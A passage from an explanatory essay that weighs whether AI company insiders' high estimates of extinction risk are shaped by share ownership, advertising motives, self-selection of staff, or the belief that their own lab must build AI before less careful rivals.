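Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, think human extinction from AI is less likely than AI experts do. In a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, their median estimate of the chance of it happening by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Kauk also notes a roughly tenfold gap between the two groups. Superforecasters may be better at judging probabilities, or they may underrate events with no precedent.

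Some well-informed people doubt numerical estimates of the risk or decline to give one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023, has suggested 10% to 20%, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) he calls any such estimate "a wild guess". Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, told Fortune (2026) only that the risk was "not zero".

No survey compares frontier company staff with everyone else. The 2026 panel does not publish its risk estimates by employer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports an earlier round, which found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals. But those forecasts mostly concerned AI progress rather than catastrophe, and many people in industry don't work for frontier developers.

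Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is rough evidence against simple denial, because senior staff usually own more shares and so would be expected to be less concerned. However, it is one person's impression, and senior staff also know more, which could explain their concern. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, estimates that one research run at Anthropic produced about 31 million tokens (words or parts of words) in 36 hours, roughly ten times what the most expensive consumer plan would allow. People who see unreleased models work at that scale may have good reasons to be more worried than outsiders.

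Insiders' better information could also hide a bias from owning shares. Suppose outsiders put the danger at 5%, and researchers who had seen the unreleased models but owned no shares would put it at 25%. If owning shares lowered the insiders' estimate to 15%, it would still be three times the outsiders'. High estimates from insiders therefore show only that any such bias is too weak to outweigh the other differences between insiders and outsiders.

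### Fear as advertising

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. If the post had been an advertisement, it would probably have mentioned the power of AI and left out the lack of a plan. Coxon adds that executives and senior researchers express sharper fear in private than in public, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. If he is right, their public warnings understate what they think, which would be hard to explain as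 advertising, though the evidence would be stronger if the private conversations became public.

Money could still raise estimates of danger in a less deliberate way. The median member of the 2025 panel expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier companies did. Investors reward a belief in rapid progress, and that belief makes AI seem more dangerous as well as more valuable. By the panel's medians, someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the risk for 2050 at about 3%, while someone certain of rapid progress would put it at 5%. An executive whose fortune depended on rapid progress might therefore overestimate both the profits and the danger, so a high estimate of danger doesn't prove that a person's judgement is free of financial influence.

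### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who resign in public or talk to reporters are a small and unusual part of the workforce. At a Harvard event on AI risk, audience members answered nearly the same question as the researchers of 2023. Their median answer before the discussion began was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. They had chosen to attend, and people who choose to speak out about AI may differ from their colleagues just as much. Kokotajlo, for instance, put the chance of catastrophe at 70% in 2024.

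The staff who remain are not a neutral group either. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), company researchers said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join frontier developers. One said that leaders raised concerns about automated AI research unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. A doctoral student, by contrast, doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all. Staff at companies that attract believers and talk openly about danger would give high estimates even if owning shares had no effect on anyone's judgement. The gap between companies and universities is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of money.

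### Better us than them

Bias may instead affect insiders' belief that their own company has to build AI. Coxon, quoted by TechSpot, says staff at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Marks, who still works there, likewise says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

That belief may be correct. Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff understand the stakes better than many people at OpenAI do. But he also told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. This is the most direct insider testimony that beliefs were distorted, though it concerns beliefs about rivals rather than the size of the risk. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he spent only four months at Anthropic and was describing a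 feeling rather than a measured error.

The industry's history gives some support to his suspicion. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. Some of their colleagues later left to start Anthropic, and Musk started xAI. Each new company added a competitor, and its founders presented it as a safer alternative. At most one of the four can be the most careful, so if each company's leaders believe theirs is, at least three are wrong. Altman's 2015 email shows the same reasoning before OpenAI had any investors, so money need not be the cause, though it may make the belief harder to give up.

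Insiders disagree about whether executives also underestimate the danger. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the safety risks, whereas Marks finds more concern among senior staff. Marks may mean senior researchers rather than executives, and the complaints may come mainly from one company.
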